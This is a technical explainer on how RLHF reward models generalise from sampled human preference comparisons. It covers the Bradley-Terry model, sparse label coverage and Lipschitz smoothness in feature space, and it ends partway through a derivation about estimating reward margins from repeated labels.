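# Lipschitz reward functions and generalisation from sampled preferences

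## How does a reward model learn from comparisons, and what must it guess?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number estimating how good people would find the response. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that adjust a large language model towards responses people prefer. People supply the reward model's training data by comparing responses, usually two at a time. They can compare only a small number, so the model must also score responses that nobody compared. Whether those scores are reliable depends on how the quality of one response relates to that of another. One possible assumption is Lipschitz continuity, which means here that responses close together in the network's internal representation have similar rewards.

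### From choices to numbers

Developers learn a score from data because for many tasks they cannot write one down. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour, which nobody has a formula for. Most people can tell which of two jokes is funnier, though. A program can often check the answer to a mathematics problem, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes some newer training recipes that have a separate stage for such checks. Developers use reward models for much of what a program cannot check.

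A record in a preference dataset has three parts: a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Typically a language model writes both responses and a human annotator picks one. Chaudhari and colleagues argue that giving an absolute grade takes more mental effort and is less consistent than choosing, and that ranking $N$ responses produces $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses yield six comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable annotators may still disagree, and that an annotator may reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong.

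To turn choices into numbers, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It posits a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, an unknown function behind people's preferences, and assumes that only the difference between two rewards affects the choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the true rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82, so roughly 82 of 100 independent annotators would pick the first response. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Disagreement among annotators is therefore useful because we can estimate the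 size of the reward gap from how often they disagree, whereas a ranking alone would give only the order.

This model is an idealisation, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats it as a local approximation to a more complicated feedback process. A single fixed reward also averages over all labellers, and Chaudhari and colleagues note that the average may match no individual's preferences.

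Training never reveals $r^*$. The developer has a reward model $r_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and chooses the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. That amounts to minimising the average, over all labelled pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\big).$$

If a pair's current scores differ by 1.5 and the annotator chose the response with the higher score, the loss is $-\log 0.82$, about 0.20. If the annotator chose the other one, the loss is $-\log 0.18$, about 1.70. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label moves the scores. Its size is 0.18 for the expected label, which widens the gap, and 0.82 for the surprising label, which narrows it. With 82 expected labels and 18 surprising ones, these effects cancel, so the scores settle at the true difference of 1.5. According to *Deep Reinforcement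 Learning*, this loss remains the most common objective for reward models.

### From text to a score

Statisticians first used the Bradley-Terry model for settings like tournaments, where each player meets others many times and has their own strength parameter. Most responses, by contrast, appear in the data only once, and the new responses that users receive don't appear at all. A reward model therefore needs one function that covers every prompt-response pair, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) stresses. The same paper traces the idea of predicting strength from measured features to 1973 work by Springall, who assumed that ability was a linear combination of features.

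In a modern reward model a language model supplies the features. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long vector of numbers at each one. The usual design takes the vector that the final layer produces at the last token, the last hidden state, as a representation of the whole prompt and response. The function from text to vector is the feature map, $\phi(x,y)$, and the vector for one particular pair is its feature context. A small "head" then turns the vector into a score, generally by a weighted sum:

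$$r_\theta(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top w.$$

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) presents the same linear form, which goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where the reward model started as a random linear function of the language model's final output vector. Theorists often simplify further. In *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) remove the last layer of a pretrained language model, treat the rest as a known and fixed feature map, and estimate only the weights $w$. In practice, developers usually train the language model's parameters along with the head, so the feature map changes during training. Applying a guarantee that assumes fixed features to such a model therefore requires some care.

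### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model generates $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

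$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

In both uses the reward model scores text that no annotator has compared, which is much of its appeal. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as a form of semi-supervised learning, in which labelled examples train the reward model and unlabelled ones then improve behaviour. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, during which the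 language model wrote new responses.

The penalty offers some protection. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that it keeps the language model near the responses on which the reward model is accurate. But Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that it does not directly address the reward model's errors, and that the annotated responses generally did not come from the starting model. Staying close to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ therefore does not guarantee staying close to the labelled data.

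### How little the labels cover

Chaudhari and colleagues measure the shortage of labels with two fractions. They use "context" for the prompt, so context coverage is the number of annotated prompts divided by the number of possible prompts. Output coverage is the number of annotated responses divided by the number of possible responses to the annotated prompts. With $\mathcal{C}$ for contexts, $\mathcal{O}$ for outputs, $\mathcal{O}'$ for the possible outputs to annotated prompts and the subscript HF for human feedback,

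$$\kappa = \frac{\lvert\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{HF}}\rvert}{\lvert\mathcal{C}\rvert}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\lvert\mathcal{O}_{\mathrm{HF}}\rvert}{\lvert\mathcal{O}'\rvert}.$$

Preference datasets cover a minute fraction of possible prompts and responses. The early LLaMA models had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^{20}$, or around $10^{90}$, prompts of 20 tokens. A million annotated prompts would cover one part in $10^{84}$ of these. Responses are longer, with about $10^{450}$ possible strings of 100 tokens, and a typical record contains two responses.

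Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no language model would write, but the sensible ones are still too numerous to compare. If only two tokens made sense at each position, a 100-token response could take $2^{100}$ forms, about $10^{30}$. The open training recipe Tülu 3 used roughly a million preference pairs. Even if all of them had been for a single prompt, they would have covered under two parts in $10^{24}$ of the sensible responses to it.

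Low coverage matters because the labels don't determine the reward of unlabelled responses. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that this is true even if feedback reveals the exact true reward of every annotated response. Fitting a reward model is then ordinary regression, but it is still underdetermined. If a function fits the data perfectly, adding any function that equals zero on the annotated responses gives another perfect fit. Infinitely many functions therefore fit the data, and almost all of them are wrong about the responses without labels.

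Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Response A recommends blotting with cold water, B recommends scrubbing with hot water, and C recommends pouring on white wine. A hundred annotators compare A with B, and 82 choose A. The Bradley-Terry fit gives A a reward about 1.5 higher than B's, say 1.5 for A and 0 for B. The loss doesn't depend on C's reward. If that reward is 10, best-of-three selection returns C; if it is −10, selection returns A. A million more labels on A and B would estimate the gap between them more precisely but still wouldn't constrain C's reward.

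More generally, if a design splits the items into groups that are never compared with each other, "no amount of data" will settle the ranking between items from different groups, according to *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021). Ford showed in 1957 that a unique finite estimate exists exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. When this condition fails, some group has either never been compared with the rest or never won against them, as *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) explains. An ordinary preference dataset, with two responses and one label for each prompt, fails Ford's condition at every prompt. If each response had its own free parameter, the best fit would place the preferred response infinitely far above the rejected one.

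Reward models escape this only because all responses share the same parameters. With a fixed feature map, one training step on the pair A and B moves the weights $w$ in the direction $\phi(A) - \phi(B)$. The score of C then changes in proportion to

$$\phi(C)^\top\big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big).$$

If C's vector points more towards A's than towards B's in this sense, training on the label that prefers A to B also raises C's reward. Whether C should get a higher reward depends on what people think of white wine on carpets, and the label contains no evidence about that.

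### An offset for every prompt

The labels leave something else open, even for responses that annotators did compare. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so every term in the loss is a difference within one prompt. Add a constant $b(x)$ to the scores of all responses to prompt $x$, and it cancels:

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + b(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + b(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Scores of 1.5 and 0 for the carpet responses fit the comparisons exactly as well as 101.5 and 100, because adding the same constant to both leaves their difference unchanged. That constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so a higher score for a carpet response than for a poem does not by itself show that the carpet response is better.

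The offset is harmless in the two standard uses of a reward model. Best-of-$n$ selection compares responses to one prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions which differ only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal language model under the penalised objective. The offset matters when scores from different reward models are combined. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median or minimum over several reward models, which is meaningless if each has its own offsets, so they added a small penalty that pushes the two rewards in each pair to sum to zero. The offset also limits what comparisons can reveal about smoothness. It could differ greatly between two nearly identical prompts without changing the probability of any label, so the data can provide evidence about how reward differences vary, but not about how the reward itself varies from one prompt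 to the next.

### What fills the gap

A trained reward model still gives C a definite score. Something other than the labels must have contributed to that score, and two experiments suggest what it was.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size. They pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each five times. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source, with a standard deviation below one percentage point in the two tasks with human preference data. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 new responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. These picks do not seem to have been equally good, since reward models from other pretraining runs rated the chosen responses significantly lower than the model that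 had chosen them did.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models can fill the gap in a systematic way. They examined two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favoured variants of "Freedom". The team then trained its own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. The difference between the two families narrowed early in training and then levelled off, and mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more. With a third family, Qwen, a difference remained even at that size. One-word answers are an unusual test, and the team's own training runs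 used small models. Still, the starting model, and with it the feature map, is the likely source of the difference, because the scores differed even though the labels were the same.

More labels reduce the problem but don't remove it, because there will always be far more possible responses than compared ones. Learning from a sample requires an assumption about the true reward that relates the reward of an unseen response to the rewards of seen ones. The coverage fractions include no such assumption. They are based on counts of strings, so a response with one comma moved is as new as a response on another subject. An assumption based on similarity would distinguish the two cases, but it requires a measure of distance between responses, which the feature map provides.

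## What does it mean for a reward function to be Lipschitz in feature space?

A reward function is Lipschitz in feature space if there is a limit on how fast the reward can change as the feature vector changes. Let $z = \phi(x,y)$ be the feature context of one prompt-response pair and $z'$ that of another. If the true reward depends on the text only through this vector, the condition is

$$|r^*(z) - r^*(z')| \le L\,\lVert z - z' \rVert \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

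Here $\lVert z - z' \rVert$ is the distance between the two vectors, usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which the inequality holds for every pair. It is the reward function's maximum steepness, measured in reward per unit of distance. Close responses must have similar rewards, but distant responses can have equal rewards.

Saying that reward depends on a text "only through this vector" is already an assumption. If a feature map gives two texts the same vector but people value them differently, the right side of the inequality is zero while the left side is positive, so no $L$ can satisfy it.

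### Four responses to one prompt

The carpet question now has four responses: A (blot with cold water), B (scrub with hot water), C (pour on white wine) and a new one, D (blot with lukewarm water). Real feature vectors are long. *Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) uses vectors with 4,096 coordinates, extracted from a Llama model. For this example, suppose that two coordinates are enough and that we can see the true rewards. A is at (0, 0) with reward 1.5, B at (3, 4) with reward 0, C at (0, 4) with reward −0.5, and D at (0.6, 0.8) with reward 0.7. For each pair, $L$ must be at least the reward gap divided by the distance between the two responses.

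| Pair | Reward gap | Distance | Gap ÷ distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 5.00 | 0.30 |
| A and C | 2.0 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| A and D | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 3.00 | 0.17 |
| B and D | 0.7 | 4.00 | 0.18 |
| C and D | 1.2 | 3.26 | 0.37 |

The smallest $L$ that fits all six pairs is 0.8, set by A and D. A and C have a much larger reward gap than A and D, but they are also four times as far apart. A fifth response could raise this figure but not lower it, so a constant computed from a sample is a lower bound on the constant for the whole region.

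### When the condition has content

Any rewards would have given some finite $L$ here. If D's reward were 1,000, the pair A and D would need an $L$ of at least 998.5, but the function would still be Lipschitz. Finitely many distinct points form finitely many pairs, so there is a largest ratio of reward difference to distance, and $L$ can equal that ratio. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit can also write only finitely many responses, so every reward function on them is Lipschitz for some $L$, as long as responses with different rewards have different vectors. Claiming that the true reward is Lipschitz without bounding $L$ therefore rules out almost nothing.

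The Lipschitz condition restricts the reward function only if $L$ is small enough. If all rewards lie within a range of width 10 and no two feature vectors are closer than 0.01, every possible reward function satisfies the condition with $L = 10/0.01 = 1{,}000$, so only a smaller constant excludes any. Even a small constant doesn't restrict the rewards of distant pairs beyond the range itself. With $L = 0.8$, the rewards of two responses more than 12.5 apart may differ by the full 10.

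*Aligning Few-Step Diffusion Models with Dense Reward Difference Learning* (2024) tries to validate a Lipschitz assumption for image generators that turn noise into a picture over a few steps. It takes 156,800 pairs of steps, divides each difference in reward by the distance between the generator's internal states, and uses the largest ratio as an empirical estimate of $L$. But the largest of finitely many ratios would be finite whether or not the assumption held. The paper's observation that the constants for different reward functions fell in a narrow range is more informative. It would also be more informative to check whether the ratio keeps growing as the sampled pairs get closer together.

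### Units and metrics

The Lipschitz constant $L$ depends on the units of both the features and the rewards. Multiplying every feature vector in the example by 10 reduces $L$ from 0.8 to 0.08, even though the responses are the same. Doubling the rewards instead raises $L$ to 1.6.

The Bradley-Terry model fixes the unit of reward, because a reward difference of 1.5 always means a preference probability of about 0.82. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* derives the model by assuming that each annotator perceives the true reward plus a personal bias and picks the response that seems better. The Bradley-Terry formula follows if the difference between the two biases has a standard logistic distribution. The unit of reward therefore depends on how much annotators vary. If a more uniform group of annotators had half the spread, reward differences between the same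 responses would have to be twice as large to account for the choices, and $L$ would double.

Theorists scale features by convention. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* scales every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1, "without loss of generality". Rescaling doesn't affect whether a Lipschitz constant exists, but it changes the constant's value. *Lipschitz Dueling Bandits over Continuous Action Spaces* (Sharma, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the same unit cube and sets $L = 1$. It studies an algorithm that repeatedly picks two options from a continuous range and learns only which one won. The paper measures distance as the largest difference in any single coordinate, so two options are at most 1 apart and their rewards differ by at most 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, no option could then beat another more than 73% of the time. If annotators prefer some responses 95% of the time, a constant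 of 1 is too small on that scale.

The constant also depends on the choice of distance. The four carpet responses have $L = 1.00$ if the distance is the largest coordinate difference, and $L = 0.57$ if it is the sum of the coordinate differences. For vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the Euclidean distance can be up to 64 times the largest coordinate difference, so the constants reported for the same function could differ by a factor of 64. If the distance is the angle between two vectors, which is a common way to compare language-model representations, no value of $L$ satisfies the condition, because B and D lie in the same direction from the origin but have different rewards.

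One way to remove the units is to multiply $L$ by the greatest distance in the region and divide by the greatest reward gap. In the example this gives $0.8 \times 5 / 2.0 = 2$, and rescaling the features or the rewards doesn't change it. The result is always at least 1. A value near 1 means the reward changes gradually across the region, while a value of 1,000 means that somewhere it changes a thousand times faster than it would on an even slope. The result still depends on the choice of distance function.

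### Conditions that are easy to confuse with it

Continuity is weaker than the Lipschitz condition. A continuous function has no jumps, but its steepness can grow without limit. For example, $\sqrt{z}$ is continuous for $z$ between 0 and 1, but it is not Lipschitz there. From 0 to 0.0001 it rises by 0.01, a ratio of 100, and this ratio grows without limit as the interval shrinks towards 0, so no constant $L$ can bound it.

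Hölder smoothness adds an exponent. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the condition is

$$|r(z) - r(z')| \le L\,\lVert z - z' \rVert^{\alpha},$$

and $\alpha = 1$ gives the Lipschitz condition back. The function $\sqrt{z}$ satisfies the version with $\alpha = 1/2$ and $L = 1$. At a distance of 0.01, that version allows a reward gap of 0.1, whereas the Lipschitz condition with the same $L$ allows only 0.01. Smaller exponents are thus more permissive about close responses, which are the ones for which a smoothness assumption is supposed to help.

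An exponent above 1 in the same formula would force the reward to be constant. For example, with exponent 2 and $L = 1$, if a path of length 1 is divided into a thousand equal steps, the reward can change by at most one millionth on each step, and so by at most one thousandth over the whole path. Finer steps lower this limit towards zero. Mathematicians therefore use exponents above 1 to restrict derivatives instead. In the definition that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* adopts, an exponent of 1.5 means that the reward and its first derivatives are bounded, and that the first derivatives satisfy a Hölder condition with exponent 0.5. This excludes kinks, which the Lipschitz condition permits. For example, a reward that is flat up to some point in feature space and then declines at a steady rate is Lipschitz, but it has no derivative at the point where the decline starts.

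Optimisation theorists use "$L$-smooth" for yet another property, that the gradient is Lipschitz. On an unbounded region, neither property implies the other. The gradient of $z^2$ is $2z$, which is Lipschitz with constant 2, but $z^2$ is not Lipschitz because its slope grows without bound. The function $|z|$ is Lipschitz with constant 1, but its gradient is not Lipschitz because it jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Even when a function has both properties, the two constants can be very different. A steep straight line has a large Lipschitz constant, but the Lipschitz constant of its gradient is zero.

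Linearity in the features is a much stronger condition than any of these. D lies one fifth of the way from A to B, so a linear reward would fall by one fifth of the gap between their rewards, to 1.2 at D, but D's reward is 0.7. The four rewards are therefore not linear in these features, even with a constant offset, although they are Lipschitz with a moderate constant. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) analyses both linear and non-linear rewards. When the true reward is not linear, the paper's error bound for RLHF contains an extra term that more comparisons do not reduce.

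### Global and local constants

The steepest part of a reward function determines its Lipschitz constant for the entire space. Suppose the reward along a line is 0 until $z = 0$, climbs linearly to 3 by $z = 0.1$ and stays there, perhaps because a medical answer changes from a harmful dose to a safe one. The global constant is 30, even though the reward is flat everywhere outside the climb. A guarantee that uses this constant treats the flat parts as equally steep, which makes it very pessimistic about most responses.

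A local constant is the largest ratio among points within some radius of a given point, so it can be 0 in one place and 30 in another. The steep places are hard to find, and averages don't help. The study of image generators reports the mean, median, and 95th and 99th percentiles of its ratios, along with the maximum. The first four describe the typical steepness well, but none of them bounds the reward gap of a particular pair.

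Some algorithms need only a local condition. Sharma and colleagues mention Hierarchical Optimistic Optimization (Bubeck and others, 2011), which relies on the behaviour of the reward only around its maxima. That algorithm observes a noisy reward for each option it tries, so it can correct an overestimate. Best-of-$n$ selection with a finished reward model has no such correction. It selects a bad response whenever the model mistakenly gives that response the highest score, so smoothness near the best responses isn't enough.

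### Across responses and across prompts

The feature context encodes both the prompt and the response, so the condition at the start of this section applies to any two prompt-response pairs. These can be two answers to the carpet question, or an answer to the carpet question and an answer to the same question about a rug. The data can show different things about these two cases.

For responses to one prompt, the Lipschitz condition limits the reward differences, and annotators' choices depend only on these differences. Across prompts, reward differences also depend on the offset $b(x)$, which can be changed without affecting comparisons within a prompt. Suppose the carpet and rug questions, with the same answer to each, have feature vectors 0.1 apart. Adding an offset of 100 points for the rug question raises the ratio of reward difference to feature distance for this pair to about 1,000.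 We therefore cannot tell from comparisons within prompts whether a particular $r^*$ is Lipschitz across prompts.

A more sensible claim is that the reward is Lipschitz for some choice of offsets. Annotators could contradict this claim. For example, if cold water scores 1.5 higher than hot water for the carpet, and both answers have nearby counterparts for the rug, the gap for the rug should also be close to 1.5.

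Comparisons between responses to different prompts would determine the offsets. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* allows them, since it treats the reward as a single function of the embedding and its theory doesn't require both responses to share a prompt. An annotator would then have to decide, for example, whether an answer about carpets is better than a poem.

### Which function is Lipschitz?

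Papers on preference learning apply the word to several different functions, and many of these uses do not restrict what people might prefer.

The theorems in Sharma and colleagues' paper and in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* both assume that the true reward is smooth. Sharma and colleagues consider options such as the settings of a recommendation policy, and assume the reward is Lipschitz with $L = 1$. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* deals with text. It assumes a known embedding and a Hölder-smooth reward, with a single constant bounding the reward's size, derivatives and Hölder ratio. It also assumes that comparisons with a very lopsided preference probability are rare.

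Tao and colleagues, who generate artificial training pairs by perturbing feature vectors, use a Hölder condition with an exponent of at most 1. Unlike the other conditions, it applies to the "best possible" reward network, meaning the one with the lowest expected loss among all networks of a given design. They defend it by noting that networks with bounded weights and standard activation functions are continuous in their inputs. Continuity alone is not enough to make a function Lipschitz, as $\sqrt{z}$ shows, but these networks are Lipschitz because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. The best network is therefore smooth because of its architecture, even when people's preferences change too abruptly for any network in the class to match.

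The logistic function, which converts reward differences into choice probabilities, has a slope of at most 1/4. If the reward has constant $L$, the probability that a response beats a fixed rival therefore changes by at most $L/4$ per unit of distance. Smooth rewards thus imply smooth preference probabilities, but the converse can fail because the logistic function is nearly flat at large reward differences. When a reward difference grows from 5 to 10, the probability rises only from 0.993 to 0.99995, so a steep rise in reward can have almost no effect on the choices. Sharma and colleagues avoid this by keeping reward differences between −1 and 1, where the slope is at least about 0.197.

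In other work, the Lipschitz function is the training loss, as a function of the model's parameters. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (2024) proves this property for a preference-learning loss and its gradient, using the fact that the slope of $\log\sigma$ never exceeds 1. Such results limit how much the loss changes when a training step adjusts the parameters, but they do not relate the reward of one response to that of another.

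Lipschitz conditions can also apply to a policy, which is the language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses. The training method in *AMPO* (2025) selects which sampled responses to penalise, on the assumption that a response close to a penalised one will also have a low probability. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the difference between two log-probabilities is Lipschitz in the policy, with a constant governed by $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability the policy may assign. A whole response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, which makes $1/p_{\min}$ at least $10^{30}$. The bound is still correct for text of that length, but it is almost uninformative.

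Reinforcement learning outside language models has a close relative of the reward assumption. *Breaking the Grid* (2026) assumes that actions with similar embeddings have similar expected long-term rewards, and offers examples in which this is easy to believe: moving a delivery by five minutes or 100 metres barely alters its cost. The paper also describes an ideal, a bi-Lipschitz embedding, that adds a lower limit:

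$$L_1 \lVert \phi(a) - \phi(a') \rVert \le |Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')| \le L_2 \lVert \phi(a) - \phi(a') \rVert,$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected long-term reward of action $a$ in situation $s$. The lower limit is very demanding. Two equally good actions must have the same vector, so a sonnet and a limerick that people like equally would have to coincide. On a continuous region with two or more dimensions no function can satisfy both limits, because a continuous function there always takes the same value at some pair of separate points.

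### The linear head

Most reward models satisfy a Lipschitz condition automatically. Their final layer computes $r_\theta = \phi^\top w$, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$|\phi^\top w - \phi'^\top w| = |(\phi - \phi')^\top w| \le \lVert w \rVert\,\lVert \phi - \phi' \rVert.$$

The two sides are equal when the vectors differ in the direction of $w$, so over the whole feature space the Lipschitz constant is exactly the length of $w$. With $w = (0.3, -0.4)$, it is 0.5. A step of length 1 in the direction $(0.6, -0.8)$ raises the score by 0.5, while one in the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves it unchanged. Nika and colleagues assume a linear true reward whose weight vector has length at most $F$, so its Lipschitz constant is also at most $F$.

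This fact is of very little use for a trained reward model. A developer could multiply all features by 10 and divide the weights by 10, which would reduce the constant tenfold without changing any score. The inequality also doesn't restrict the feature map. Inserting the word "not" is a tiny change to a text, but it might move the last hidden state a long way, and the score with it. To bound the change in score per edited word, one would need to multiply the constant by a second one that bounds how far each word edit can move the feature vector.

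The inequality also doesn't involve the true reward. The Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models that favoured "Love" and "Freedom" would each be Lipschitz in their own features if they had the usual linear head, yet they disagreed about what was best. If a model's reward changes gradually across a region where people's judgements change sharply, the model will be wrong there despite being smooth.

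Whether the true reward $r^*$ is Lipschitz with a useful constant depends on both people's preferences and the feature map. If the feature map had a single coordinate equal to the true reward, $r^*$ would be Lipschitz with $L = 1$, however erratic people's preferences were. A feature map that placed a correct answer very close to an incorrect one would require a huge constant even for very orderly preferences. If the feature map changes during training, the constant changes with it, even when people's preferences stay the same.

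## How does a preference between two sampled responses carry over to unseen ones?

A preference between two sampled responses carries over to two unseen ones when the preferred response's reward exceeds the other's by a large enough margin and the unseen responses are close enough to the sampled ones. The Lipschitz condition determines how large the margin must be for given distances. The calculation is short when the margin is known, but annotators' labels don't reveal it directly, and estimating it is most of the difficulty.

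### From one pair to its neighbours

Suppose annotators have compared responses $a$ and $b$, and we want to know whether people would also prefer an unseen response $a'$ to another unseen response $b'$. The argument needs four premises:

- A true reward $r^*$ lies behind people's choices.
- This reward is Lipschitz in feature space, with a known constant $L$.
- We know the reward margin of the sampled pair, $m = r^*(a) - r^*(b)$, and it is positive.
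- The unseen responses are near the sampled ones: $a'$ is at distance $d_a$ from $a$, and $b'$ is at distance $d_b$ from $b$.

Between $a$ and $a'$ the reward can fall by at most $L d_a$, so $r^*(a') \ge r^*(a) - L d_a$. Between $b$ and $b'$ it can rise by at most $L d_b$, so $r^*(b') \le r^*(b) + L d_b$. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

$$r^*(a') - r^*(b') \ge m - L(d_a + d_b).$$

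If $L = 2$, the margin is 1.5, and the distances are 0.2 and 0.3, then the new margin is between $1.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $1.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 2.5$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people prefer $a$ to $b$ with probability 0.82, and they prefer $a'$ to $b'$ with probability between 0.62 and 0.92.

The guarantee shrinks as the distances from $a$ to $a'$ and from $b$ to $b'$ grow, and it vanishes once they sum to $m/L = 0.75$. No argument from the same premises can extend it. The Lipschitz condition also applies to $a$ and $b$, so a margin of 1.5 requires them to be at least 0.75 apart. If they are exactly 0.75 apart, then distances summing to 0.75 allow $a'$ and $b'$ to be the same response, with equal rewards.

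In the carpet example, where $L = 0.8$, response D (lukewarm water) is at distance 1 from A. Since A beats B by 1.5, D must beat B by at least $1.5 - 0.8 = 0.7$, which is the true margin. Response C (white wine) is at distance 3 from B, so the lower bound on A's margin over C is $1.5 - 2.4 = -0.9$. A is in fact better than C by 2.0, but C is too far from B for the sampled preference to guarantee that A is better.

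The unseen responses may answer a different prompt from the sampled ones, as long as the reward is Lipschitz after adding some constant to all the rewards for each prompt. The constant can differ between prompts because it cancels when we subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt.

The premise that a true reward exists can fail too. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) cites experiments by Tversky in 1969 in which people's preferences were intransitive. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function fits those preferences. A weaker version of the argument would still hold if the preference probability itself changed gradually with the features of both responses. If it changed by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, as $L = 2$ implies under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of 0.82 would fall to no less than 0.57, a slightly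 weaker bound than the 0.62 obtained through the reward.

### Bounds from known scores

Before turning to labels, it helps to see what smoothness would provide if annotators could report exact rewards. Suppose we know the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of responses with feature vectors $z_1, \dots, z_n$. Each one limits the reward at a new point $z$, and the tightest limits together give

$$\max_i \big(r_i - L\lVert z - z_i\rVert\big) \;\le\; r^*(z) \;\le\; \min_i \big(r_i + L\lVert z - z_i\rVert\big).$$

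The left side is the lower envelope and the right side is the upper envelope. In two dimensions, the upper envelope is the lowest surface formed by a set of cones, each standing on its tip at a known reward. Both envelopes are called McShane-Whitney extensions because they extend a Lipschitz function from a few points to the whole space without increasing its Lipschitz constant. For functions with several outputs, such as separate scores for helpfulness and safety, *Weak limits of quasiminimizing sequences* (2020) notes that the formula may increase the constant by a factor that depends only on the number of outputs.

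Both envelopes pass through the known rewards and are $L$-Lipschitz, and any weighted average of the two has the same properties. Every value between the envelopes at $z$ is therefore a possible reward for $z$ under the premises. Narrowing this interval requires more data or a stronger assumption.

If we know only that A has reward 1.5, B has reward 0, and $L = 0.8$, then D's reward must lie between 0.7 and 2.3. C is further from both A and B, so its interval is much wider, from −1.7 to 2.4, and C could be better than A or worse than B. Learning that D's true reward is 0.7 doesn't narrow C's interval, because D is close to A and far from C. In general, the midpoint of a response's interval differs from its true reward by at most $L$ times the distance to the nearest scored response.

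The same construction helps when a reward is uniformly continuous but not Lipschitz. *McShane-Whitney extensions in constructive analysis* (2018) uses it to approximate such functions from above and below by Lipschitz functions, to within any chosen tolerance. For example, $\sqrt{z}$ has no Lipschitz constant on $[0, 1]$, but $\min(\sqrt{z}, 2.5z)$ has a constant of 2.5 and is never more than 0.1 below $\sqrt{z}$. If the true reward were $\sqrt{z}$, margins would carry over as if $L$ were 2.5, with a further loss of at most 0.2.

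Comparisons give information only about differences between rewards, so even with perfect comparisons, the envelopes can still shift up or down together. But the Lipschitz condition limits how much rewards can differ between groups of responses that nobody has compared with each other. For example, if a response in one group is 0.1 away from a response in another, and $L = 2$, their rewards differ by at most 0.2.

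### From labels to margins

A single label is a noisy measurement of the margin's sign. When the true margin is 1.5, about 18% of annotators pick the worse response. One label for $a$ over $b$ is compatible with a large, small or negative margin, so it doesn't establish the margin that the inequality for unseen responses requires.

Repeated labels make the margin measurable. We count how often $a$ wins and then invert the link, which is the function that turns reward differences into probabilities. For the logistic link, a winning share $\hat p$ gives

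$$\hat m = \ln\frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}.$$

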